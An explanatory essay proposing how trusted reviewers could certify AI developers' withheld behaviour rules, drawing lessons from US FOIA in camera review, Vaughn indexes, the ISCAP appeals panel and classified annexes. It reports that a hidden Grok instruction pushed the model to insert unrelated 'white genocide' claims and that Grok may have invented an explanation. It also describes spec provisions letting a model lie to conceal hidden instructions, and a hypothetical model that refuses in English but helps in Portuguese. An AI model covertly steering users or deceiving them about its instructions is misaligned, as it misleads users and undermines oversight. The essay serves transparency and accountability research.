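# Certifying withheld AI behaviour rules: lessons from in camera review and classified annexes

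## What AI behaviour rules are withheld, and what a reviewer would have to certify

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its AI model should act, including which requests it should refuse, whose instructions take priority when two conflict, and how it should treat a user in distress. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution. Both companies also steer their models with rules outside these documents, and outsiders have no direct way to learn all of them.

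One remedy is to let somebody trusted read the withheld rules and report on them to everyone else. Governments have long handled other secrets this way. Judges read classified records in private, inspectors general review surveillance files, legislators receive secret annexes to public laws, and engineers inspect code that its owner will not release. For AI, this would need a *trusted reviewer*, a person or body allowed to read the full specification, and a *certificate*, the reviewer's public statement of what they read, checked and found. How much the reviewer could honestly certify depends on what the companies withhold and why.

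### Where the rules sit

Several other texts shape a chatbot, and any of them can contain withheld rules. A *system prompt* is text that a company places ahead of every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The company can rewrite it in minutes. A specification takes effect more slowly, through training. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the usual process. The company writes down the values it wants, researchers and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, and the model learns from them over weeks or months. A *usage policy* sets rules for people rather than for the model. OpenAI's covers what customers may do with ChatGPT and with the API, the interface through which other businesses build on its models.

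*Training data* is the bulky material this process produces. At Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and the company trains later models on the results. Where people produce the data, they work from instructions, which are also behaviour rules. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford research centre, grades the company's disclosures about its models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI scores zero for the instructions it gives to people who generate data, because it disclosed none. A company could therefore publish its whole specification and still withhold rules that appear only in the prompt or in a contractor's handbook.

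### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave out

In both the February (OpenAI's *Model Spec*, 2025) and October (OpenAI, 2025) editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI conceded that the public version "may not include every detail" but called it "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". The company went further when it announced the February edition in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), saying it intended the section "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason it has for wanting a model to refuse a request. A year later, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the document aims to list all the high-level policies that matter for evaluation, but not "every internal policy distinction".

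Together, these statements amount to the claim that every major rule is public, that some of the detail is withheld, and that none of the withheld detail contradicts the public text. An outsider can test the model for signs that this claim is false but cannot check it against the withheld text.

The withheld detail can include binding rules. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and neither users nor business customers can override those at the level it calls "system". Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, rules at that level can come from the Spec itself, from "detailed policies", or from messages that OpenAI inserts into a conversation.

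Asking the model reveals little about its withheld rules. OpenAI classes its non-public policies and system messages as privileged information, and compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual. The agent uses the manual to answer questions but should not disclose its text, its structure or even its existence unless policy allows. In one of OpenAI's examples, a hidden instruction bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. The approved response is to decline, because answering "no" would be a lie and answering "yes" would disclose the instruction. OpenAI permits the model to lie only as a last resort, when someone has designed a question so that refusing to answer would itself reveal the secret.

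At least one omission is marked. In an example about growing a larger quantity of a biological agent, the word "REDACTED" replaces the agent and the method, so a reader knows that something is missing and can guess why. Readers get no such sign when a policy is unpublished.

The text also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and another in August 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, a service that republishes such notices, OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Outsiders can't tell from such a notice whether the company dropped the retired rules or moved them to an internal document. At a minimum, a certificate would have to name the edition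 it covers.

Anthropic published the full text of Claude's constitution and described it as the final authority, with which any other training or instruction should agree. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, date its release to 21 January 2026 and give its length as 84 pages. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledged that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. In the announcement, Anthropic did not name those models or describe the rules they follow instead. It also reserved the right to give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice, cybersecurity requests and tool integrations. Anthropic says these should never conflict with the constitution, but it did not promise in the announcement to publish them. A reviewer who checked only the constitution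 for redactions would therefore miss both the guidelines and the specialised models.

### How hidden rules have come to light

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting content standards for the company's chatbots had allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. There was no security reason to keep the passages secret. The problem was the rules themselves, which people inside the company had written and could read, but which Meta changed once people outside could read them too.

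The hidden rule is less clear in the Grok episode of the same year. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI apologised, blamed a rogue employee and published the system prompt. Grok generated an explanation that someone had added an instruction to treat the genocide narrative as real and to work it into answers "even if the query is unrelated". AI Futures Project repeats this text but warns that Grok may have made it up. Some observers also suspected that the instruction had entered through a peripheral tool rather than the prompt, in which case a rule requiring prompt publication would not have revealed it. The public therefore saw the behaviour and a cleaned-up prompt, but never a reliable copy of the offending rule. In an earlier episode, xAI's chatbot had been instructed not to mention Musk's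 role in spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee for that as well.

Google's Gemini image generator put black and brown people into pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers because of a line in its prompt about representing groups equally. The line ended with an instruction not to mention or reveal the guidelines. The Grok and Gemini rules came to light because they produced absurd results. A hidden rule that tilted answers slightly and plausibly would have been much more likely to last.

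### Reasons for secrecy and the case for reviewed gaps

Companies have four usual reasons for withholding a behaviour rule, and they are not equally good.

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold a rule. A rule that forbids a model to explain a dangerous technique may have to describe the technique. OpenAI says that some of its detailed policies against revealing hazardous information contain that information themselves. Publishing a full list of the worst methods would help anyone who wanted to use them.

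A related worry is that publishing the rules would help people evade them. Anthropic's supplementary guidelines cover, among other subjects, jailbreaking strategies, which are tricks users try in order to get a model to break its own rules. Publishing how the model should recognise a trick would help people design a better one. Once a trick is widely known, though, keeping the countermeasure secret protects much less.

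Trade secrecy covers rules that cost money to develop and that a rival could copy. OpenAI already cites "competitive reasons" among its reasons for hiding its models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Companies can easily overuse this justification, because almost any internal document has some commercial value, and a company embarrassed by a rule can usually call it proprietary.

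The last category is national security, where the secret may not belong to the company. According to AI Futures Project, nuclear specialists who tested Anthropic's models did not tell the company what they were testing for. A reviewer of rules in such a field would need permission from a government as well as from the company.

AI Futures Project weighs these reasons against the harm that secrecy could do. In the near term, it worries that a chatbot could covertly steer its users, for example by nudging millions of them towards its owner's politics or answering a sad user with an advertisement for an antidepressant. In the long term, it worries about who will hold power. If AI systems come to run much of the economy, a great deal could depend on whether their specification tells them to obey the chief executive even against their ethical rules, or to follow the company only through its normal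 procedures and never into anything illegal. People can object to the first kind of rule only if they see it in time. The group recommends that companies publish both prompts and specifications, because publishing prompts prevents hasty tampering but a patient manipulator would work through training instead. It also suggests that governments consider requiring disclosure, and that a mandate in one large market would be enough to force disclosure everywhere.

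It makes an exception for hazardous passages, which a company could black out if it justified the redaction and gave a reason to believe the redaction was honest. In the group's half-joking example, the company tells readers that the next part lists secret bomb-making techniques, and that a "Union Of Concerned Bomb Scientists" has read it and found nothing extraneous that should alarm the public.

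A company could publish one specification and train on another. AI Futures Project argues that ordinary corporate law deters this. Carmakers could lie about emissions and banks about deposits, but most do not, because regulators and investors punish an explicit lie far more harshly than silence. It also argues that if whistleblowers had legal protection, someone on the training team would report the secret version and the company would face a charge of securities fraud. This argument is persuasive for outright lies but much weaker for hedges. A company that admits its public text "may not include every detail" has said nothing false, whatever the missing details are, so an employee who disliked one of them would have no lie to report. A certificate would be useful here because it would replace the hedge with specific statements that could turn out to be false.

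### Five things a certificate might vouch for

A *redaction* removes a passage from the public version of a document and marks the gap. *In camera* review is a judge's private reading of material that the public, and often the opposing party, may not see. A proceeding is *ex parte* when the judge hears from only one side. A *security clearance* is a government's formal finding that a person is fit to have access to classified information up to a given level.

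These terms describe who reads the withheld text and under what conditions, but not what the reader can vouch for afterwards. The bomb scientists in the illustration could confirm that a list covers only bombs, but they would not know whether the company had a second list or whether its model obeys the first. An assurance about a secret text can cover five separate matters, and a certificate that does not distinguish them will lead its readers to assume more than the reviewer checked. A fictional developer, Larch, will illustrate the five. It publishes a specification with thirty marked redactions and gives a reviewer the full copy.

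*Is this the whole text in force?* Suppose Larch keeps a thirty-first rule in a separate file: "When users ask about lawsuits against Larch, answer in one sentence and change the subject." A reviewer who never sees the file could report truthfully on the other thirty passages and still mislead anyone who relies on the report. Reading the passages cannot show that no others exist. To certify that, the reviewer would need access to the systems in which Larch trains and runs its model, interviews with the staff who write the rules, or a signed statement that exposes the company to penalties if it is false. The reviewer's answers to the other questions also cover only the rules they saw.

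The reviewer would have to certify that each redaction is justified by its stated reason. Suppose Larch blacks out two sentences and labels them a weapons hazard: "Refuse all questions about the compound named below. Do not mention that our previous model answered them." The first may deserve that label, but the second is embarrassing rather than hazardous, and Larch should publish it. The reviewer needs to know enough chemistry to judge the danger. They also need a *redaction index*, a public list that gives each withheld passage a number, a general description and the company's reason for withholding it.

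A reviewer would have to certify that the hidden rules are consistent with the public ones. Larch promises in public that its model will treat political disputes even-handedly, but a hidden rule reads: "On proposals to tax data centres, give the objections first and at greater length." This rule clearly contradicts the promise. Most cases will be harder to judge, since hidden detail nearly always narrows a public rule somewhere. A public promise to discuss chemistry freely still holds if a secret list forbids five syntheses, but probably not if the list covers half the school syllabus. A workable threshold is the *material redaction*, one that would change a reader's conclusion if it were lifted. OpenAI has made some firm commitments that a future reviewer could test in this way. For instance, it has pledged never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise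 the model's objectivity on purpose. A reviewer with access to those messages could say whether any of them appears to do so.

A reviewer may have to certify that the hidden rules are *acceptable*, meaning that they meet a stated standard. Suppose Larch sells its model to employers with a hidden rule that reads: "If a worker appears to be organising a union, flag the conversation to the employer." Even if the reviewer has the whole text, the rule really is a trade secret, and nothing in the public specification contradicts it, many people would still want to know about it. Similarly, a reviewer who checked only whether the document was complete and the secrecy honestly explained could have passed Meta's standards on conversations with children. The certificate has to name the standard it applies, such as the law of a particular country, the company's own published principles, or a list of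 things no hidden rule may do. Otherwise it certifies only that the rules suit the reviewer's personal taste.

A reviewer would have to certify that the deployed model follows the hidden rules, as well as that the rules themselves are acceptable. Larch has an unobjectionable hidden rule: "Never help with the attacks on water systems listed below, whoever asks." The model refuses in English but helps in Portuguese, and a reviewer who only read the rule would miss this. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind a revision of the text or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured compliance with the public Model Spec at between 72% and 89% across six of the company's models. Compliance with hidden rules is more awkward to check, because a test question about a secret rule can reveal the rule. The reviewer would have to keep the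 questions secret too, and the public would have to take the score on trust.

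## Judges reading records withheld under the US Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless they fall within one of nine exemptions, and a requester who thinks the agency has misused an exemption can sue. The judge may then read the disputed pages in private and order their release. Judges have had this power over classified records since 1974, so independent readers have been checking agencies' redactions for decades. They have mostly checked whether the reason an agency gives for a redaction is valid.

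### From request to private reading

In the 1970s Ellen Ray and William Schaap each wrote to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asking for "a copy of any file you may have on me". The CIA replied that it had no files on them but had documents that mentioned them, which it refused to release. They appealed within the agency, lost, and went to court. Their case reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which has shaped much of the law on these disputes. The court ruled in *Ellen L. Ray and William H. Schaap, Appellants, v. Stansfield Turner* (1978), known as *Ray v. Turner*.

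Few requesters go to court. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) reports that agencies received 818,271 requests in fiscal year 2017 and that requesters filed 651 lawsuits.

An agency must tie each refusal to an exemption. The CIA relied partly on Exemption 1, which covers classified records. Such a record is exempt only if a presidential order allows officials to keep it secret and they have "in fact properly classified" it under that order. President Obama's 2009 order lists eight categories of information that officials may classify, including weapons systems and intelligence methods. An authorised official must also decide that disclosure could be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage.

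Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. If an AI developer gave a federal agency its unredacted behaviour specification, the agency would probably use this exemption to withhold the text from requesters.

An agency can also refuse to say whether a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built with CIA money to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a reporter asked for records about the project, the court accepted that their existence was a secret, although newspapers had already published leaked documents about it. Schulhofer points out in *Access to National Security Information under the US Freedom of Information Act* that a successful Glomar response leaves the judge with nothing to read. Schulhofer cites a judge who worried in 2005 that the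 CIA was using the response to hide possible violations of law, but thought the courts had little scope to examine the matter. A developer that refused to confirm or deny having unpublished policies would likewise leave its reviewer with nothing to read.

Ray and Schaap's case involved ten known documents. The CIA released parts of some and defended withholding the rest with a sworn statement from Eloise Page, a senior official in its operations directorate. Page described one document as a three-page memorandum about "Rennie Davis and Friends", based on the debriefing of a sensitive source. The CIA withheld all three pages under three exemptions, arguing that releasing any meaningful part would identify the source. The trial judge saw no sign of bad faith, accepted Page's statement and declined to read the documents.

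The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because Page had not matched each exemption to a particular part of the document, or explained why the CIA could not release what the source had said without identifying the source.

The court was enforcing a procedure it had devised five years earlier in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Before that ruling, an agency could withhold hundreds of pages behind a general statement that they were exempt. The requester could not argue about pages they had never seen, so the judge had to search through the material alone. Under *Vaughn*, the agency must analyse the withheld material in manageable segments and supply an index that links each segment to the reason for withholding it. The requester's lawyers can then challenge particular entries. The judge can inspect the disputed documents in private, and can appoint an assistant called a special master if there are too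 many. This *Vaughn index* is the legal forerunner of a redaction index for a behaviour specification.

The index also has weaknesses. The law professor Margaret Kwoka, whom Perlin quotes, argues that agencies fill their indexes with stock phrases. The two sides then dispute whether the index is detailed enough instead of whether the documents are exempt. Courts have also treated the index as a reason to deny requesters the questioning and document exchange available in other civil cases.

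An agency cannot withhold a whole document just because one passage is validly classified. The Act requires it to release "any reasonably segregable portion", meaning whatever it can separate from the exempt material. The D.C. Circuit did not expect judges to go through each page removing words, but it would not excuse an agency from indexing because the work was tedious. Many courts apply the same duty to legal reasoning, which an agency may withhold only if it cannot be separated from classified facts. This approach would suit behaviour rules, because a developer can often hide a dangerous detail and publish the instruction around it. OpenAI did this when it blacked out the name of a biological agent and left the rest of the example visible.

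### How Congress gave judges the power to look

When the Act was new, judges could not review whether a document had been rightly classified. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an affidavit stating that officials had duly classified a document was enough to withhold it, and that judges could not read the document to check.

Congress set out to reverse this the following year. The Nixon administration objected that judges lacked the expertise, and a Senate committee proposed a compromise under which a judge would uphold secrecy unless it had no "reasonable basis". The full Senate removed that wording. According to the law review note *Executive Privilege and the Freedom of Information Act*, President Ford then vetoed the bill, largely because he believed it unconstitutional. Ford asked Congress to restore the reasonable-basis test, but Congress overrode his veto without doing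 so.

The amended Act requires judges to decide each claim *de novo*, meaning afresh and without presuming that the agency is right. The agency must prove that the exemption applies, and the judge may read the records in private. However, the report that accompanied the final bill asked judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit about classified records, because officials have special insight into the harm that disclosure could do. It also said that the agency should have a chance to prove its case by affidavit or testimony before a judge ordered a private reading.

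In *Ray v. Turner*, the D.C. Circuit said that judges should not routinely read withheld documents on the theory that "it can't hurt", and that a specific affidavit may make reading them unnecessary. But a judge who feels uneasy may read them without first finding that the agency acted in bad faith. The court added that even officials who would never lie may have "an inherent tendency to resist disclosure", which judges can take into account. Chief Judge Skelly Wright noted in a separate opinion that a judge reading privately has no help from the side seeking release, and that no affidavit can make up for this.

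For about a decade judges read classified records fairly often, and one read 340 documents in a case decided in 1981. Schulhofer argues that many courts then adopted a presumption against reading them. Under one common test, the judge rules for the agency without reading the withheld documents if its affidavits describe material that logically falls within the exemption, nothing in the case record contradicts the affidavits, and there is no sign of bad faith. Requesters seldom have evidence to contradict the affidavits because they have not seen the documents. Schulhofer concludes that most courts now apply the reasonable-basis test that Congress rejected in 1974.

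Sometimes the requester cannot read the agency's explanation either. In *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (1979), the D.C. Circuit approved secret affidavits and accepted that they would mean "some sacrifice to the pure adversary process". The Department of Justice warned agencies against using them indiscriminately, quoting the same court's view that they should be a last resort because the requester cannot respond.

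### How often judges disagree with the agency

Requesters almost always lose these cases. Mart and Ginsburg (2014), in *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion*, studied Exemption 1 rulings by trial judges in Washington and by federal appeals courts. Requesters won fully or partly in six of the 163 Washington trial rulings between 1974 and 2012, or 3.7%.

That figure does not by itself prove that judges defer too much, since agencies could be right nearly every time. The pattern also extends beyond classified records. Paul Verkuil, another legal scholar, had expected courts to uphold agencies 40–50% of the time under de novo review, but found that they did so in 90% of Freedom of Information cases, and in 89% when he left out the Exemption 1 cases.

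Perlin therefore tested whether the quality of an agency's explanation affected the ruling. If judges were examining the explanations, agencies that gave bad ones should have lost more often than agencies that gave good ones.

Perlin collected federal rulings issued after the 2009 classification order, taking every relevant case found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. Separate rulings in one case, and separate sets of records in one ruling, counted as separate entries. Perlin then graded the agency's sworn declarations from 0 to 3 without looking at the outcome, and considered the Vaughn index where one was available. A declaration that merely asserted that documents "contained intelligence sources and methods" earned a low grade. To earn a high grade, it had to describe a concrete harm and explain how release would cause it, for example by exposing the planned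 transfer of a prisoner to an unnamed ally.

| Grade of the agency's declaration | Entries | Agency upheld | Undecided | Agency reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

The "undecided" column includes rulings in which judges told the agency to explain itself better. Judges could have done this whenever a declaration was inadequate, but only three of the 21 entries are undecided. Perlin also ran two statistical models, and the quality of the declaration had no statistically significant effect on the outcome in either. One of the models controlled for the classification level of the records, whether the judge read them privately, the use of secret declarations and the party of the presidents who had appointed the judges.

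The 76.2% figure is good evidence that a poor explanation usually suffices. The evidence that quality had no effect is weaker, because only five of the 106 entries were reversals and 21 inadequate declarations are too few to detect a modest difference. By a standard calculation, the true rate at which courts uphold inadequate declarations could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%, which includes the 85.4% rate for clearly adequate ones. A larger study might find that good explanations help somewhat.

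The grading was also partly subjective. To check it, Perlin asked ten Yale students who did not know the study's purpose to score a random set of declarations, and their average scores matched Perlin's. When an agency had also filed a secret declaration, Perlin gave it the highest possible grade to be fair, so the top group includes explanations that no outside researcher could assess. The study leaves out cases that ended without a published ruling, and those cases may have led to more disclosure.

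An agency can also be right to withhold a record but explain its decision badly. Perlin tried to show only that many judges upheld secrecy without requiring the agency to justify it, not that they reached the wrong results. About 39% of the declarations were clearly adequate, so agencies could often write an adequate one.

### What a private reading adds

Judges in Perlin's sample read the withheld records in only a small percentage of cases, and doing so made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. Mart and Ginsburg reported that the characteristics of the parties were the best predictor of disclosure, though Perlin's summary of their work lists private reading among the factors that may matter. Neither study shows whether reading the records changes a judge's mind, because judges choose when to read them and are more likely to do so when the agency's account already looks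 doubtful. A fair test would need to assign private readings at random, or at least compare cases in which judges started with similar doubts.

In one case described in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, an agency gave two incompatible accounts of the same withheld section of a video. The court gave the agency several chances to correct its submissions, then ordered a private viewing. The written descriptions were poor but still useful, because the judge could tell from the contradiction where to look.

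Private proceedings can also reveal that an agency has more documents than it has acknowledged. Several Muslim organisations and individuals in California asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for its records on them. By withholding documents, the government misled the trial judge into thinking that it had met all its obligations. The judge learned that other relevant documents existed only in private proceedings. Schroeder, in the appeals ruling *Islamic Chura Council, et al v. FBI, et al*, called the judge "justifiably annoyed". The FBI's account of its records was incomplete, and nobody could have discovered this by studying the documents it had acknowledged.

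Judges who read the same withheld text can disagree about whether to release it. A trial judge in New York privately examined two legal memoranda from the Department of Justice and wrote a neutral phrase that the government could substitute for certain secret words. In 2012 an appeals court read the unredacted memoranda, along with secret declarations, and decided that the government had properly classified the information. According to a Department of Justice summary of the case, the court reversed the disclosure order, including the part covering the compromise wording. The public could compare the two rulings, but without seeing the disputed words.

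Another such reversal came in a case that ended in 1990. According to a Department of Justice history of such rulings, a trial judge reviewed the CIA's secret affidavits and ordered the agency to release some classified information. The appeals court returned the case to the judge, who then allowed the CIA to withhold most of the material but still ordered some disclosure. The appeals court reversed that order too, under a different exemption.

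An agency can show a secret text to selected outsiders without being forced to publish it. The FBI let civil rights and civil liberties groups read unredacted chapters of its investigations and operations guide, a rulebook for its staff. The groups had two hours to read about 100 pages and could take notes, but had to return the chapters. A court later held that the FBI could still redact the chapters in the public version, according to FOIA Wiki's *Waiver and Prior Disclosure*. This is a helpful precedent for letting a trusted reviewer read withheld AI behaviour rules, though a developer should allow much longer than two hours.

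### Why judges defer, and the replies

The usual argument for deference is that officials who work on intelligence or weapons can foresee consequences that a judge would miss, and that a judge who wrongly orders disclosure cannot make the information secret again.

Schulhofer accepts that officials often have expertise but argues that they also have reasons to hide things that would merely embarrass them. Courts routinely decide technical questions by hearing from experts, and they could do the same with secrets. Deciding whether to release a record also requires weighing the value of openness against the risk of harm, and judges have more practice at that than security officials do. A judge may be justified in trusting an official's expertise on how a weapon works, but the official must still explain why releasing a particular paragraph would be dangerous.

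University of Chicago Law School's *Tom Ginsburg on "[Dis-]informing the People's Discretion* describes a "secrecy heuristic", in which people are more inclined to believe a document because it is classified. Ginsburg suggests that judges may share this bias. A reviewer of AI rules might similarly give a label such as "weapons hazard" more weight than the text beneath it justifies.

Another argument against letting judges read withheld records is that every additional reader could leak them. An older Department of Justice guide cites a D.C. Circuit ruling that showing a court fewer documents makes disclosure less likely and makes the source of a leak easier to trace. The members of Congress who backed the 1974 amendments argued that judges could handle secrets without endangering security. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit the number of readers and control their copies, but it does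 not justify excluding readers altogether.

Agencies also rely on the *mosaic theory*, which holds that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), requesters sought the amounts the CIA had paid in legal fees. The court accepted that the figures might help someone identify a covert transaction, although nobody could identify a danger in the figures themselves. Intelligence analysts do combine information in this way, but Schulhofer argues that the theory can justify almost any refusal. Courts have used it to protect the CIA's total budget for 1947, and one court accepted that the agency could withhold all the information it held from public sources, because an official who tried to pick out the harmless items might miss a clue.

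An AI developer could similarly argue that users can learn a little from each published refusal rule about how to get round the others. To test this claim, a reviewer would have to ask what other information an attacker would need, whether it is available, and what the attacker could do with the combined information.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) is the best-known warning against accepting government secrecy claims without reading the document. It concerned the *state secrets privilege*, a separate doctrine that lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said disclosure would harm national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the claim although no judge had read the report.

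The government later declassified the report, and a daughter of one of the dead men found a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance but did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families tried to reopen the case and lost in 2005, when an appeals court accepted that the Air Force could have been protecting technical details of the bomber itself. A judge who read the report in 1953 might have deferred on that point too. But the judge would have known that the report contained little about the secret equipment, and could have asked whether the Air Force could release the account of the engine failure separately.

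The state secrets privilege is much harsher on people seeking information than the Freedom of Information Act is. Schulhofer notes that the government can use the privilege to protect a whole document because of its subject, and that judges must dismiss a case that cannot fairly go ahead without the secret. Under the Act, an agency must review a document section by section and release what it can. These duties are worth copying, though courts have often enforced them weakly.

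### A cleared expert who could not decide the case

Some cases involve too many records for a judge to read. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Department of Defense for records of the failed April 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The department withheld all or part of about 2,000 documents, totalling some 14,000 pages. The newspaper eventually gave up because of the cost, but R. Scott Armstrong, the reporter behind the request, carried on.

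The trial judge's law clerks would have needed security clearances to help review the records. The department offered a random sample of them, but the judge chose to appoint a special master, Kenneth Bass, a lawyer who had advised the Justice Department on intelligence policy and had held a top-secret clearance. The judge told Bass to choose a representative sample and summarise the arguments that each side had made or could make, but forbade him to recommend an outcome.

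The department asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the appointment, but the court refused. Wald (1988), in *In Re United States Department of Defense*, explained that a random sample, such as every fiftieth page, can miss an unusual document. For a representative sample, someone looks through the whole collection and picks documents that are typical of each kind. This takes judgement, which an interested party could use to pick the documents that best support its case. The judge was therefore entitled to give the job to a neutral person, provided that the judge made the final decision.

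Judge Kenneth Starr dissented, arguing that the trial judge had not explained why a random sample would fail. Starr thought that if the judge suspected the government would cheat, the judge should say so openly. He also quoted an earlier warning that a judge who carefully checks everything a special master does saves little time, while a judge who does not is in effect letting someone who is not a judge decide the case. The limits on Bass's role reduced this problem but did not remove it, because whoever chooses the sample influences what the judge sees.

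Bass read all the documents and in December 1989 reported on 28 of them. *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense* (Oberdorfer, 1991), the trial judge's ruling on that report, describes five categories of dispute that Bass identified. They included documents that officials seemed to have classified only after the original request, information that former officials had published in their memoirs, and "open secrets" that an informed person could work out. Armstrong, who could not see the documents, responded with four volumes of public material that might duplicate what was in them.

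The department then asked to re-examine its claims. According to Perlin, it later released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. The department had not identified that document to the court in its declarations or index.

Oberdorfer found that most of the department's reasons met the lenient standard for showing harm, but that its explanations had serious gaps. The department had withheld code names that had already appeared in books by former senior officials, without saying what further damage releasing them would do. Its main declaration devoted just over seven pages to a document of more than 250 pages and made little attempt to describe each deletion. The judge ordered the department to explain itself better but did not order it to release the material. By then the request was ten years old. *Washington Post v. U.S. Dept. of Defense* (Oberdorfer, 1992)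 records that the following year the department was disputing the special master's bill.

The court learned more by combining Bass's knowledge of the secret files with Armstrong's knowledge of what was already public than it could have from either alone. Before reading the withheld rules, a reviewer of a behaviour specification could similarly invite outside researchers to submit evidence and questions.

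Sampling is useful only if the reviewer records the errors it reveals. In the D.C. Circuit's *Raymond T. Bonner, Appellant, v. United States Department of State* (1991), the two sides had agreed on a sample of 63 documents. While preparing its index, the State Department decided that it could release 19 of them in full, citing changed circumstances and the passage of time, but it did not explain why it had originally withheld them. If withholding them had been a mistake, the department had probably made similar mistakes with documents outside the sample.

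A later court was stricter with the FBI. The agency called its new releases discretionary, while the requester argued that they showed an error rate of 76%. The court agreed with the requester and held the FBI's index inadequate, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rare victories in recent FOIA cases raise questions about judicial deference*. A certificate based on a sample should therefore give the error rate the reviewer found before the developer made any corrections.

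### An appeals panel inside the government

A person who wants a classified record can also request mandatory declassification review, which does not involve a judge. If the agency refuses to declassify the record, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The Secretaries of State and Defense and the heads of other national-security bodies appoint senior officials to the panel. *Highlights of Activities of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*, the panel's report for 2002, explains that it also hears challenges from people who have authorised access to classified information and think it is wrongly classified. The panel also rules on agencies' requests to exempt old records from automatic declassification.

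The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) disagrees with agencies far more often than judges do. Between 1996 and fiscal year 2015 it reviewed over 2,400 documents, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). It released more information from over 1,800 of them, about three-quarters, and declassified 694 in full. The panel decides by majority vote, so the agency that wants to keep a document secret cannot veto its release.

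These figures are not directly comparable with the 3.7% success rate in court. The court figure counts rulings, while the panel's figures count documents and treat a document as a success even if the panel releases only a few more lines. Many of the panel's cases also concern old records, which are usually less sensitive. For example, the National Security Archive's *Interagency Panel Grants Archive Appeal, Also Releases 9/11 and Taiwan Documents* (2016) reported a release about a 1977 dispute with Taiwan over uranium enrichment.

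Even so, the panel's record weakens the argument that outsiders should defer to an agency because of its expertise. The panel's members have that expertise too, and when they read the documents they usually find something that the agency could have released. Unlike most judges, they know the subject and routinely read the text. They are less independent than judges, though, because they all work for the executive branch and the agency under review may have its own member on the panel. An AI company that wanted independent expert reviewers would have to look beyond its own staff. Unredacted credits the panel with fairness but finds that its example has had no appreciable effect on how some agencies classify.

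## Classified annexes to US intelligence laws

Judges and the appeals panel review the records of executive agencies, but they don't review most of the secret texts that Congress writes. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists quotes an official advisory board's finding that the classified records of congressional committees never go through declassification review, in *A Growing Body of Secret Intelligence Law* (Secrecy News, 2015).

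The most regularly issued of these texts are *classified annexes*, secret documents that accompany the yearly laws on intelligence and defence. They resemble a behaviour specification with unpublished rules attached, because Congress refers to the annex in the public law and gives part of the annex legal force.

### How a public law points to a secret one

Congress normally passes an annual intelligence authorisation act, which limits what the intelligence agencies may spend and gives them new duties. The act for fiscal year 2026 is one division of a larger defence law, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Much of the intelligence act is ordinary public legislation, such as a ban on using the Chinese AI service DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

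The spending limits are mostly secret. In section 6101 Congress authorised money for intelligence without giving a figure. Under section 6102, the amounts "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations prepared to accompany this division". Lawmakers can give a separate document legal force by naming it in the law instead of reprinting it, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. In earlier years the schedule also set staffing levels, but section 6102 mentions only amounts.

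One account is partly public and partly secret. Congress authorised $678,853,000 for the office that manages the intelligence agencies as a group, plus any additional amounts in the secret schedule, so the public figure is only a minimum.

The schedule is part of a longer annex, in which the intelligence committees explain their decisions and give the agencies directions. In 2015 the Senate committee described a few of these directions in a public report, which Secrecy News quotes. One required a plan for managing the intelligence workforce, and another required five agencies to plan their move to a shared computer system. These directions seem harmless to publish, but they may not be typical, because the committee chose which ones to disclose.

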